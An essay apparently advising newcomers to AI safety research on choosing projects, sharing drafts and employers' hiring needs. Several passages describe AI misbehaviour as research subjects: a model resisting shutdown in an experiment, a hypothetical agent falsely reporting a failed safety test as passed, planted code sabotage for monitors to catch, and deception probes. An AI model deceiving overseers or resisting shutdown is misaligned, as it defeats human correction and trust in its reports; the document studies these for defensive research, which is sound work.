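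Wentworth assumes that researchers are looking in the wrong place and links to earlier arguments for this. Alice, Bob and Carol are illustrations, and he gives no figures for how many people resemble them. It would also be hard to prove him wrong about Carol, because he treats any defence of an easier problem as a possible rationalization, even though the easier version is sometimes a useful step.

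LessWrong users who later reviewed the post disagreed about it. One thought much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritization of problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS. Another found the account of Carol insightful but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

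Wentworth proposes to solve this by recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD. He says he has tried training people instead and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. This is in some tension with his earlier estimate that one summer of exercises saved people three years, although coming up with better project ideas is easier than making progress on the hardest problems.

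A project can also start from a serious threat model but end up not addressing it. Some writers call this the projection problem, because researchers project worries about superintelligent AI onto the models they can test today. These writers describe two versions of the problem.

A researcher may treat the behaviour of a current model as an early sign of a dangerous agent. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to finish a task at all costs, then shows it a message that somebody is about to shut it down. The model tries to prevent the shutdown, and the experimenter calls this self-preservation. But the instructions conflicted, and the model may have just followed the first one. A newcomer could check by removing "at all costs" or by telling the model which instruction takes priority. If the behaviour disappears, the experiment has found a badly specified task, which may still be worth knowing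 about.

In the other, a researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe ends up doing ordinary product safety. They reason that alignment matters most, that they should therefore align current systems, and that this means testing and monitoring current products. Companies already have commercial reasons to do that work. It may also speed up AI adoption, much as safer self-driving cars would lead to more of them on the road.

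Chen's ten failures are hard to divide into those that companies have a commercial reason to fix and those closer to the usual threat models. Any company selling a chatbot wants to stop it from inventing facts or leaking personal data. Power seeking fits the second group better, and deception could belong to either, depending on who is deceived about what. A company with a commercial reason to work on a problem may still not do enough. Chen and colleagues argue that because companies already use frontier models as agents, failures in the models' behaviour could be catastrophic now. That weakens the objection to studying current models, but a newcomer still needs to say which failure would cause which harm.

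### How far experts agree on a good project

A newcomer could ask a more experienced researcher whether a project is too large or too remote from the risk, but experienced people may disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured disagreement among researchers while building a test of AI models' research judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experimental safety projects, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. The researchers had six months to four years of experience, so some were newcomers.

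At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the others agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, people who hadn't taken part in it agreed 68% of the time. When the researcher felt less confident, agreement stayed close to chance.

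The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, so these are fairly clear cases. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. For a typical pair, 53% is probably a better guide than 77%.

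Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed on factual questions, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each, which is less than mentors usually get. The proposals had also been selected for quality over several rounds, which probably removed the worst ones. Mentors may agree much more about real newcomers' proposals, since it is easy to see when a project is far too large for one person to finish in the time available.

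AI models are not yet a good substitute for a mentor when a newcomer has to choose between two projects. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the human label 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. Those near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs of proposals, a model's score could easily be off by 10 points, so the ranking means little. The human labels also came after a discussion, which the models didn't have.

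*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research published up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 project proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often identified the right tasks and methods, but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Newcomers who have a topic but no project are stuck at a similar point.

Employers want research taste, but one mentor's dislike of a proposal is weak evidence that a newcomer lacks it. The mentor's reasons are more useful. If the mentor says that somebody has already done the experiment, the newcomer can check. If the mentor doubts that a technique will work, another mentor may well expect it to, and a short experiment might show who is right.

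### From "detect deception in AI" to a two-week question

A newcomer can at least prevent some misreadings by writing down exactly what the project is. Suppose they have two weeks, one GPU and the idea "detect deception in AI". The table shows how to narrow that idea in steps.

| Question | What is still too broad |
|---|---|
| How can people detect deception in AI? | Deception could mean lies, misleading truths or a hidden goal |
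| How can people tell when a language model states something it knows to be false? | The researcher would have to establish what the model knows about every subject |
| How can people tell when a model under pressure misreports a test result it has just read? | There are many models and many ways to look for lies |
| In one small open model, does a probe catch misreported results that a reader of the report would miss? | Probably nothing |

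A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The narrower questions fit Chen and colleagues' definition of deception, which is stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured".

In the threat model, a company might have an AI agent run safety tests on a new product. The agent can tell that the impatient managers want the product to pass. It reports a pass after a failed test, the staff read only the report, and the company releases a dangerous product.

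To study a small piece of this, the newcomer uses a short program to generate a few thousand test logs, some showing a pass and some a failure. They ask the model several times whether each test passed, without any pressure, and keep only the logs it reads correctly every time. A later false answer is then likely to be a lie rather than a mistake. Then they ask again, adding a message from a manager who wants a particular answer.

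The manager should want a pass in half of the conversations and a failure in the other half, or the word "passed" could reveal which answers are lies. The manager should also sometimes want the true answer, because otherwise anyone could spot the lies by checking whether the model said what the manager wanted.

The final test has 100 lies and 100 honest answers. In half of the honest answers, the model told the truth despite the manager's pressure, and in the other half the truth was what the manager wanted. The newcomer trains the probe on separate conversations with a different kind of pressure, such as a promised bonus, so that the probe can't succeed by recognizing one manager's wording.

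The probe needs to beat two baselines. The first is a simple rule that calls an answer a lie whenever it pleases the manager. This rule catches all 100 lies and correctly clears the 50 honest answers that displeased the manager, so it is right 75% of the time without looking inside the model. A newcomer who hadn't worked this out might mistake a probe score of 74% for a good result. The second baseline is another language model that reads the manager's message and the report but not the log, because the staff in the threat model don't read the log either.

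With 200 conversations, chance can easily move a score of 75% by about 6 points in either direction. It can move the difference between two such scores by 8 or 9 points if their errors are independent. The newcomer therefore decides in advance that the probe must beat the better baseline by at least 10 points.

They also decide when to stop. If the model has told fewer than 200 lies by the end of the third day, there won't be enough for both training and testing, so they get one chance to change the pressure before dropping the question. On the tenth day, they run the final test once. If the probe falls short, they write that up instead of spending a third week trying larger models until something works.

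A company could just check the log in a case this simple. The logs are there so that the newcomer knows the truth, and a probe would be more useful where the records were too long or technical for staff to check. The write-up should avoid claiming to have caught a scheming AI, since a small model that gives in to a pushy manager may have no plan.

Wentworth would probably still say that the newcomer had chosen an easier problem over the hard one, which begins when people can't trust the evidence. A second two-week project could bring the same setup a little closer to that hard problem. Somebody could alter the log after the model had processed the original, and the newcomer could test whether the probe still shows which result the model represents as true.

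## Mentors' accounts: holding back unfinished work

A newcomer with a well-chosen project can still spoil it by showing it to nobody until it seems finished. Most projects contain a mistake or two early on, and the person who made them often has trouble seeing them. Until somebody else looks, each week's work can build on those mistakes.

Suppose a newcomer has ten weeks to find out how well AI monitors catch sabotage in code. In the first week they collect 400 short programs and have a language model plant a hidden fault in half of them. The model also adds comments and evens out the spacing in each program it edits, while the other 200 stay messy. A monitor can therefore score well just by flagging neat code.

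If the newcomer shows a mentor ten of the programs at the end of week two, the mentor may well notice that the sabotaged ones look neater. The newcomer can fix this in two days by having the same model make a harmless edit to each of the 200 unsabotaged programs. That leaves more than seven weeks for experiments.

If the newcomer instead waits until the end of week eight to share a draft, the repair still takes two days, but seven weeks of work have followed the mistake. Even if half of that work survives, such as the code that runs the monitors, redoing the rest would take three and a half weeks, and fewer than two remain. Some of the damage is also harder to spot. In week four the newcomer dropped a monitor because it scored badly, but it may have been the best one, since it ignored formatting and looked only at what the programs did.

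Weekly meetings help only if the newcomer brings material that lets the mentor spot problems. A mentor who sees only graphs of the monitors' scores could miss the flaw for two months. Suppose the mentor instead looks at ten programs each week and has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw each time. If those chances are independent, the mentor has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of noticing it within three meetings.

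When researchers work fast, a mistake found late wastes more work. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow describes leaving batches of experiments running from midnight until about 8 a.m., so that results would be ready in the morning. Running the flawed programs this way would produce misleading results much faster. Ethan Perez's *Tips for empirical alignment research* passes on the advice to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", and ten minutes with a mentor will sometimes do that better than another night of experiments.

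### What mentors said in 2022

Akash, who also described the seven traps, worked as a contractor for MATS and interviewed seven of its current and former mentors about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts. Akash posted the resulting advice as *Leveling Up* (2023) under the name Orpheus16.

The mentors said that many fellows wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone and rarely talked to others in the programme. When the most promising fellows got stuck, they read related work, emailed people, and found other fellows or researchers in Berkeley who could help. This saved the mentors time, so it also suits people who keep quiet to avoid bothering their mentor.

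Mentors also wished fellows could explain briefly in meetings what they had done and where they were stuck, then steer the conversation to what mattered most. They valued persistence after a first idea failed and a detailed understanding of AI risk, and some valued long experience with language models. Some mentors thought newcomers undervalued reading, which is nearly the opposite of Nanda's complaint.

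Akash was surprised by how often mentors mentioned motivation, mental health and social skills. Akash, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology, wondered whether that background had led to questions that prompted these answers, but mentors often put them in their top three even when the question was very open. Junior people tended to describe their own gaps differently, saying for example that they weren't clever enough or didn't have a PhD.

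Seven interviews is a small sample, and Akash doesn't say how many mentors made each point. The complaint was mainly about not asking for help, which is slightly different from hiding work, since a newcomer can ask many questions without showing anyone a draft. Fellows in 2022 also had no AI assistant that could competently review an experiment. A newcomer today could ask one to compare the two sets of programs without risking embarrassment, and it would probably spot the formatting. It would be less help in judging whether the question was worth asking, given how poorly AI models did on Baig and colleagues' test of research judgement.

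MATS has since scheduled some time for sharing work. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers a further phase for 36 fellows, MATS set up formal research management for the London group and held short talks by fellows and staff on Tuesdays. Three quarters of the fellows published a paper, a forum post or code. There was no comparison group, so the talks may not have contributed to this.

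### Why newcomers keep quiet

The usual explanations are that newcomers fear looking incompetent, hold their drafts to too high a standard, or don't want to take up a busy mentor's time. The evidence within alignment is mostly anecdotal. The first explanation fits one of Akash's seven traps, in which newcomers who don't understand something assume they are stupid, when the writer may have explained it badly or been wrong. Somebody who thinks this way will be slow to ask questions. The high standards are understandable, since newcomers have mostly read finished papers and seldom see the rough early drafts.

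Doctors in training are in a similar position, and researchers have studied them more closely. In *With a grain of salt?*, a focus group study of trainee general practitioners in Australia, several trainees said they worried that asking too many questions would burden their supervisors, who also assessed and often employed them, or suggest that they "knew nothing". Trainees asked for help more often when they were close to their supervisor, however far along they were in their training. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on medical training, reports similar worries about losing trust, independence or reputation, which supervisors made worse by complaining about earlier calls for help.

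The fear has some basis, because an alignment mentor may also write the newcomer's reference. But a mentor will probably think worse of a mistake if they first hear about it in week eight rather than week two.

### Experiments on asking for help

Psychologists have tested whether people are right to expect that a request will be unwelcome. Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, found that people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to agree. In the early studies, participants guessed how many strangers on a campus they would have to approach, then went out and asked them to fill in a questionnaire, lend a phone or walk them towards the gym. Stanford GSB's *Francis Flynn* (2008), an article about the research, gives the result as participants expecting to need 50% more people than they did. That is a smaller error, equivalent to underestimating the chance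 of a yes by a third. A later review, Bohns's *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016), covers requests to more than 14,000 strangers and puts the average underestimate at 48%. (Bohns is the Lake of the 2008 paper.)

In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley (2022) ran six experiments with 2,118 people and looked at how helpers felt as well as whether they agreed to help. In one, visitors to a botanical garden could have a free instant photo if they asked a stranger to take it. Fifty visitors predicted how the stranger would react, and the stranger then reported how they had actually reacted. In another, 107 pairs of people counted the letter "e" in printed pages, and the experimenters gave one randomly chosen person in each pair too much to finish.

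The results look very different when people ask in writing. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to complete a questionnaire, some face to face and some by email.

| Request | What was measured | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo | Helper's willingness, 0 to 10 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Taking a photo | Helper's inconvenience, 0 to 10 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
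| Counting letters | Helper's willingness, 0 to 10 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Counting letters | Helper's inconvenience, 0 to 10 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Questionnaire, face to face | People who agreed, out of 10 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Questionnaire, by email | People who agreed, out of 10 | 5.5 | 0.2 |

In a second study, Roghanizad and Bohns traced the difference to trust, which strangers gave more readily in person than by email. A newcomer's own mentor already knows them, so asking by email should be much less of a disadvantage. A newcomer who sends a draft to a researcher they have never met is closer to the students in the last row. However, the review *College Student's Academic Help-Seeking Behavior* cites a study in which students found it more threatening to ask for academic help face to face.

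The size of the request matters as well. Taking a photo takes a minute, while a mentor might need an hour or more to read a draft properly. The helpers in the counting experiment were also deliberately given less work than they could finish, and few mentors have that kind of spare time. Asking a mentor to look at ten programs is much closer to what the psychologists tested than asking them to read thirty pages.

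The researchers also disagree about why people say yes. Flynn and Lake think that refusing is awkward and that people who need help overlook this. Zhao and Epley think that people mostly want to help. In the photo experiment, 74% of those asking attributed the help at least partly to social pressure, but only 2% of the helpers did, though helpers may prefer to think of themselves as kind. The dispute matters because a mentor who agrees only out of awkwardness still loses time they would rather have kept. Zhao and Epley also failed to reproduce one of the earlier findings. Park visitors who imagined asking to borrow a phone expected 50% of people to agree, and those who imagined being asked expected 47%, a difference that could easily be chance.

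These experiments are decent evidence against the worry about imposing on a mentor, at least for small requests. But none of them tested whether helpers thought less of the person who asked, so they provide almost no evidence about the fear of looking incompetent.

Potential helpers, for their part, expect more requests than they get. Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why Didn't You Just Ask?*, asked student advisers and teaching assistants how many students would come to them during a semester. The advisers predicted 12.6 on average and got 7.6, while the teaching assistants predicted 17.8 and got 14.7. In a later study, 131 undergraduates imagined being either a new employee or a mentor and read a memo inviting new staff to ask for help. Those playing new employees thought the memo would work better if it acknowledged that asking can feel awkward than if it listed the practical benefits. Those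 playing mentors saw no clear difference.

A mentor who says "my door is always open" and hears nothing may conclude that all is well. Asking for a few raw examples every week would be safer. Newcomers can also ask plain questions instead of hinting that they want help, as they do when they write "Comments welcome" at the top of a shared document. In Flynn and Lake's research, people who needed help thought a hint would work better than a plain question, but potential helpers said a plain question would work better.

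### Private drafts and public posts

Some people go further and advise newcomers to work in public. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports on an 80,000 Hours survey of people running AI safety organisations. They strongly urged job seekers to publish projects, posts, comments and videos, though Barnes doesn't say how many of the 38 gave this advice. They said employers need to see that a candidate can do the work and is energetic and reasonable. This advice is about getting hired, and posting could help with that even if it didn't improve the research.

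Marais, a web designer trying to move into AI safety, had repeatedly heard the advice to write publicly. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Marais doubted that this was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed and replied that candidates should demonstrate success at the job they want, which usually doesn't involve writing. By that test an alignment researcher probably should publish, because writing up experiments is part of the job. Another commenter thought public writing was a strong signal for research, policy and communications roles but not for many operational ones.

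A private draft is better for finding errors early, because the newcomer can send it to a mentor in week two, even if it is still rough. But reviewing it takes the mentor's time, and the newcomer gets only one person's opinion, which other researchers may not share. Showing the draft to other fellows as well would help with both problems.

A public post can reach people who know things the mentor doesn't, and it lets others learn from a failed experiment. But making it presentable takes time, strangers may ignore it, and any mistakes stay public under the newcomer's name. Someone writing for future employers has another reason to keep polishing, so advice to work in public could make a nervous newcomer hold work back longer.

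Publication can also carry risks for other people. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a MATS fellow describes how they and a colleague found that GPT-3 deceived better when it reasoned step by step. They wrote this up within two days, but their mentor asked them not to publish it in case it helped make AI systems more capable. The fellow disagreed but complied, and felt less inclined to take the initiative afterwards. A year later the fellow considered the idea safe to share, because Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had built a better version to show at the AI Safety Summit. Showing a result to a mentor first takes little effort and leaves the choice open, which matters because a post can't reliably be taken back.

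Delaying publication can waste time, even when the work is safe to publish. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a project that began at AI Safety Camp in 2023 and took its writer 453 hours over ten to twelve months. Looking back, the writer thinks the team should have stopped after its presentation at the end of the camp and published what it had, because the extra months didn't improve the results. This is harder to see during a project, which is a reason to set a publication date at the start.

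## Interviews with employers: engineering, independence and research judgement

Employers worry about somewhat different things than fellowship mentors do, because they have to decide whether newcomers could do a job after the fellowship, usually with less help. MATS has interviewed employers twice. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In late 2025, John Teichman held another 23 for MATS and wrote up the results.

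| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | Senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists, policy experts | Hiring managers, research leads, funders |
| Main shortage | People to run experiments, and managers at growing organisations | Senior people who can supervise juniors |
| Engineering | Many developers could "drown" in a large company's code | Four specific skills in short supply |
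| New research directions | Few organisations wanted more people to propose them | Most technical organisations expected to want more within two years |

The 2024 study began as a check on the common claim that the field was short of research leaders. yams and colleagues found that this was true mostly of medium-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than original ideas. The later interviewees were different people, which may partly explain why they reported a different main shortage.

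### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS drew its three types of researcher from the 2024 interviews. yams and colleagues name Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda as Iterators, who run quick experiments and use each one to choose the next. Their Connectors include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who have turned theoretical arguments about AI into new lines of experimental work. Amplifiers mainly manage and communicate, but they also know enough to do useful research.

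Suppose an organisation worries that AI agents will hide their mistakes. A Connector might ask how people could safely use an agent they don't trust, and work out which experiments would help answer that. An Iterator might test twenty ways of monitoring the agent in a month. An Amplifier might notice that two Iterators are building the same tool and get them to share it.

The large AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators, because their safety teams had a long backlog of experiments to run and questions to turn into experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, followed by machine learning engineers. Most of these organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and didn't need a second. Organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers, because they needed people to manage their Iterators. Universities mostly wanted Iterators too,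 but they valued Connectors more than the companies did, especially for linking today's language models to older research on AI.

When asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee replied, "The ideas would have to be really good". In the comments, yams wrote that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

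Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes seemed to want to be Connectors. yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones who, in the job market of the time, could neither refine their ideas nor lead a team. They don't say how many applicants they counted as Connectors, so the size of any excess is unknown.

One commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A successful Connector often starts an organisation, so the job never appears as a vacancy. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, similarly said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that good Connectors tend to be well known already and may be running their own organisations.

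Funders are better placed to answer this objection, because a Connector without an employer needs a grant. Funders of independent research told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a fairly small number of existing directions, such as those of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. An inexperienced Connector was therefore likely to struggle to get a grant as well as a job.

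None of this shows that new ideas are worth less to the field. In *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a discussion of the study, TsviBT complained that people confuse what current researchers want help with with what solving alignment would take. If the field doesn't yet know how to turn effort into progress, its requests for staff are a poor guide to what newcomers should do. MATS replied that it was describing the jobs and funding available, and that judging which jobs should exist was beyond the study's scope. That is reasonable, but it means newcomers can't read the study as a ranking of useful skills.

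A person hiring for Anthropic's interpretability team pointed out that its most important vacancy was for a manager, though the study ranked Iterators above Amplifiers at large AI companies. yams answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a company can need a manager most urgently but need Iterators in greater numbers. Someone choosing a career would want to know how urgently each role is needed, how many openings it has, and how many people are competing for them.

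Forecasts of demand are even less settled. Most technical organisations in the 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. A few weeks later, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but that his impression was "directionally correct, but subject to change".

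### Code that other people depend on

The 2025 interviewees still valued the machine learning engineering skills that bootcamps teach. They also wanted people who could write code suited to how long it has to last, navigate a large codebase, quickly understand a team's existing tools, and coordinate with other teams.

Suppose a newcomer wants to measure how often a small model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They write an 80-line script that asks 200 questions, replies "I don't think that's right" to each correct answer, and counts how often the model changes its answer. The script has hard-coded file names and no tests. That is fine for code they will probably delete next week, and spending three days tidying it would be a mistake. In *Tips for empirical alignment research*, Perez recommends leaning heavily towards speed until poor code noticeably slows the project down.

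Now suppose the newcomer joins a company and wants to train a model not to give in like this. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, so they add a penalty for abandoning correct answers:

new loss = old loss + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula takes one line, but it has to go into a training program that forty colleagues also use.

The newcomer first has to find the code that calculates the loss, which could be spread across several files. They also need to check whether somebody has already written code for loading conversations, because a second version would add maintenance work. With λ set to zero, the program should behave exactly as it did before. Otherwise, a colleague who is halfway through comparing two models may see a difference that the newcomer caused and attribute it to their own idea.

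Large models train on many GPUs, which creates errors that a small test won't reveal. Say one GPU handles 10 conversations with an average penalty of 2, and another handles 30 with an average of 4. Averaging the two averages gives 3, but the average over all 40 conversations is (10 × 2 + 30 × 4)/40 = 3.5. The program runs without an error message either way, and on the newcomer's own machine, with one GPU, both methods give the same answer.

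The change also affects other teams. Whoever maintains the code for restarting a crashed run needs to know about λ, or the run might resume without the penalty. A reviewer who has never heard of the project has to understand the change. This isn't intellectually difficult, but someone who has only written scripts for themselves has never had to do it.

Experienced teams make errors like these too. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training a language model, lists a "subtle tensor parallelism bug" among the problems that published research leaves out. Tensor parallelism splits the numbers in a model's layers among several GPUs. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the bug was that every GPU in the group used the same random seed, the number that determines which "random" values a program produces, when each should have had its own.

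Suppose a row of four numbers is split evenly across two GPUs. If both GPUs use the same seed, both might start with 0.3 and −0.1, so the full row is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1, and half of it is a copy. The team had trained its 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens before noticing that it was doing worse than expected, and had to restart the run. A test on a single GPU could not have caught this, because the problem occurs only when two GPUs share a seed.

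This is why newcomers find the skill hard to practise. They can write a script at home, but they can't easily get a large private codebase, hundreds of GPUs and forty colleagues whose work they might break. Open-source projects are a partial substitute. A newcomer can read unfamiliar code, propose a change and have a stranger review it, though they will rarely see what the change does in an expensive training run. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey also recommended start-ups for gaining engineering experience.

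The 2025 interviewees distinguished research roles from implementation roles at the largest AI companies. A researcher might show that the penalty works, and an implementer then has to put it into the company's product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS reports that people can't study implementation work outside those companies and that it usually requires years of industry experience. The companies therefore fill most implementation roles with their existing engineers.

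A newcomer who can't do this work could still get a research job, particularly at a small organisation with little shared code. But the two kinds of work are not fully separate. yams and colleagues heard that almost every role at the large companies required very strong software skills. The person hiring for Anthropic's interpretability team said that one of its best-known papers, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, would have been impossible without research engineers.

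### Independence and research taste

MATS calls research taste perhaps "the most essential and elusive skill" for technical roles. Its definition requires both good judgement and the ability to work without constant guidance. A person can have one without the other, for example by choosing excellent projects but needing daily help with the code, or by working alone for months on a bad question.

One practical reason employers want both is that supervision time is limited. A research lead with ten hours a week for supervision can manage ten people who each need one hour, or two who each need five. Kidd said that managers at some AI companies have between 10 and 20 people reporting to them, and he believed one at Anthropic had 18. Hiring managers told him they had the money to hire but that applicants were "not at our bar". He said that meeting the bar meant being good enough to justify the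 extra management, and preferably being able to take on some of the management before long.

An employer that rejects someone for lacking independence may be short of supervisors. A newcomer who needs five hours of supervision a week might be doing well for their first year, and the employer might hire them if it had two more research leads. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but internal limits on headcount, so better-prepared applicants wouldn't have helped.

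Employers also find independence hard to recognise. MATS heard that three-month fellowships are often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If two fellows each publish a good paper, their CVs can look the same even if one chose most of her own experiments and the other's mentor suggested the next one at every weekly meeting. If a newcomer follows Nanda's advice and takes a first problem from a mentor, employers can learn little from the finished paper about whether the newcomer could have chosen a good problem themselves.

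This helps explain why employers rely heavily on references from people they trust. A mentor knows who suggested the experiments, but may still learn little from a project that went smoothly, because the fellow never had to decide what to do when stuck.

Some interviewees proposed watching candidates for longer before hiring them. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but would produce less research. These trials might work well for assessing engineering, because a month is long enough to see whether somebody can make sensible changes to an unfamiliar codebase. They would be much worse for assessing research taste, which takes far longer to show.

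Another proposal was for mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers already discount academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Alignment mentors may not be much stricter, given how generously they rated fellows in the summer 2023 cohort. Mentors would find it harder to inflate an answer about who proposed the last three experiments than a score out of ten.

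To close the engineering gap, interviewees suggested giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase to which they would submit changes for review. They also thought researchers should learn more about forecasting, the economics of computing power and which threat models are plausible. This could help newcomers explain why a project matters, though it wouldn't necessarily help them decide when to drop it. The sixth proposal, placements in government, was for policy careers. MATS reports no trial of any of these proposals.

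### What BlueDot and 80,000 Hours heard

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same demand for independence. BlueDot spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work on their own and "hit the ground running". In the engineering profile, the ideal candidate has written good code at a large technology company or fast-moving start-up, can turn vague requirements into a working system, and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. The ideal research lead is a recognised expert with publications. Few newcomers would fit either profile, but BlueDot presents them as illustrations, assembled from several organisations.

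BlueDot also heard that employers want applicants who care about AI risk, can explain why in their own words, and ideally have made career choices that show it. Part of the reason is that these organisations, most of which have fewer than fifty staff, can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with another reason to stay. MATS's list of technical gaps doesn't include motivation, perhaps because many of the people its interviewees meet have already chosen an AI safety fellowship.

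80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), another account of the survey of 38 leaders that Barnes described, is much more encouraging. Several respondents said that one to three years of experience in a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired, but they excluded technical AI research from this. An experienced operations manager might therefore need only a short course, but an aspiring alignment researcher can't assume the same.

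Survey respondents also said that the hardest people to find are good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Neither research taste nor engineering is on the list. This doesn't necessarily contradict MATS, since the head of an organisation probably thinks about all its vacancies, while a research lead thinks mainly about their own team, but it does show how much the apparent shortage depends on who is asked.

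BlueDot and 80,000 Hours agree that applicants don't need many years in AI safety itself, and both recommend BlueDot's courses. BlueDot ends its article by advertising one and saying that employers regard it as a strong signal of motivation. The survey's respondents mentioned BlueDot's courses more often than any other programme, which gives this claim some independent support. The support is weaker for alignment research because the survey excluded technical research jobs.

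### How far to trust what employers say

Both MATS studies merge anonymous interviews into a single account. Anonymity probably made people more candid about their applicants, but readers can't tell whether 3 or 20 of the 23 interviewees mentioned large codebases. They also can't tell whether the complaint came mainly from large companies, which would make it much less relevant to a newcomer hoping to join a team of eight.

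The choice of interviewees also affects the answers. Kidd said that for the 2024 study, MATS tried to reach the most senior safety person at every hiring AI safety organisation it could find. An organisation that is hiring usually has a research direction already, so it is likely to want Iterators. This selection missed people who might have founded something new but never got funding.

All three organisations that collected these views also train newcomers or help them find jobs, so they have a reason to conclude that newcomers need more training or that jobs are within reach. MATS did publish some findings that reflect badly on fellowships, including that three months is often too short to judge a researcher, so it wasn't simply advertising itself. But MATS also decided which comments from 23 conversations became the main findings.

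The sources also overlap. Kidd helped direct both MATS studies, and his views are the starting point for 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which describes a shortage of research managers. 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders say similar things, but there are fewer independent sources for this shortage than there seem to be.

Job advertisements provide a partial check on the interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. At AI companies, 46% of the postings that called for research skills (111 of 239) also called for software engineering, compared with 21% at non-governmental organisations and 12% at universities. This fits what MATS heard about companies caring more about engineering, though "research" on the board includes policy research, which probably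 explains some of the difference.

Information security was the most common skill in the companies' postings, appearing in 49% of them, compared with 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. MATS's list of technical gaps doesn't include it. Its high share partly reflects 80,000 Hours' decision to cover security jobs as well as safety jobs on its board. The board's tags also list only the main skills for each job, and there is no tag for research taste.

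Advertisements and interviews share a more basic limitation in that they show what employers want, which may not be what newcomers lack. A company may advertise for ten engineers because applicants are weak or because it has a lot of engineering to do. A position filled in two days and one that stays open for a year can look the same in the data. To find out what newcomers lack, researchers would have to give a group of them the same unfamiliar codebase or vague research question and see what they did.

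Employers' impressions might not match the results. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders or people who work on recruitment. One recruiter had been asked to screen candidates for "taste" and judgement without a shared definition of either. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that actually tested familiarity with the AI safety community.

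One organisation in the same study gave candidates work trials. Several with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well, showing good priorities and independent judgement. This is a single anecdote about operations candidates, but researchers' CVs are probably not much easier to judge.

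## Surveys of machine learning researchers: unfamiliarity with the case for risk

Employers told BlueDot that they want applicants who can explain in their own words why AI risk matters. Many skilled machine learning researchers would probably struggle to do this, because nobody has ever taken them through the argument. It usually has about five steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that can plan and act at least as well as people in most kinds of work, and they may succeed.
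2. Developers don't write a system's goals directly. They adjust the system until it scores well in training, and several different goals can lead to the same scores.
3. Instrumental convergence gives the system reason to stay switched on and to acquire money and computing power, almost whatever its goal is.
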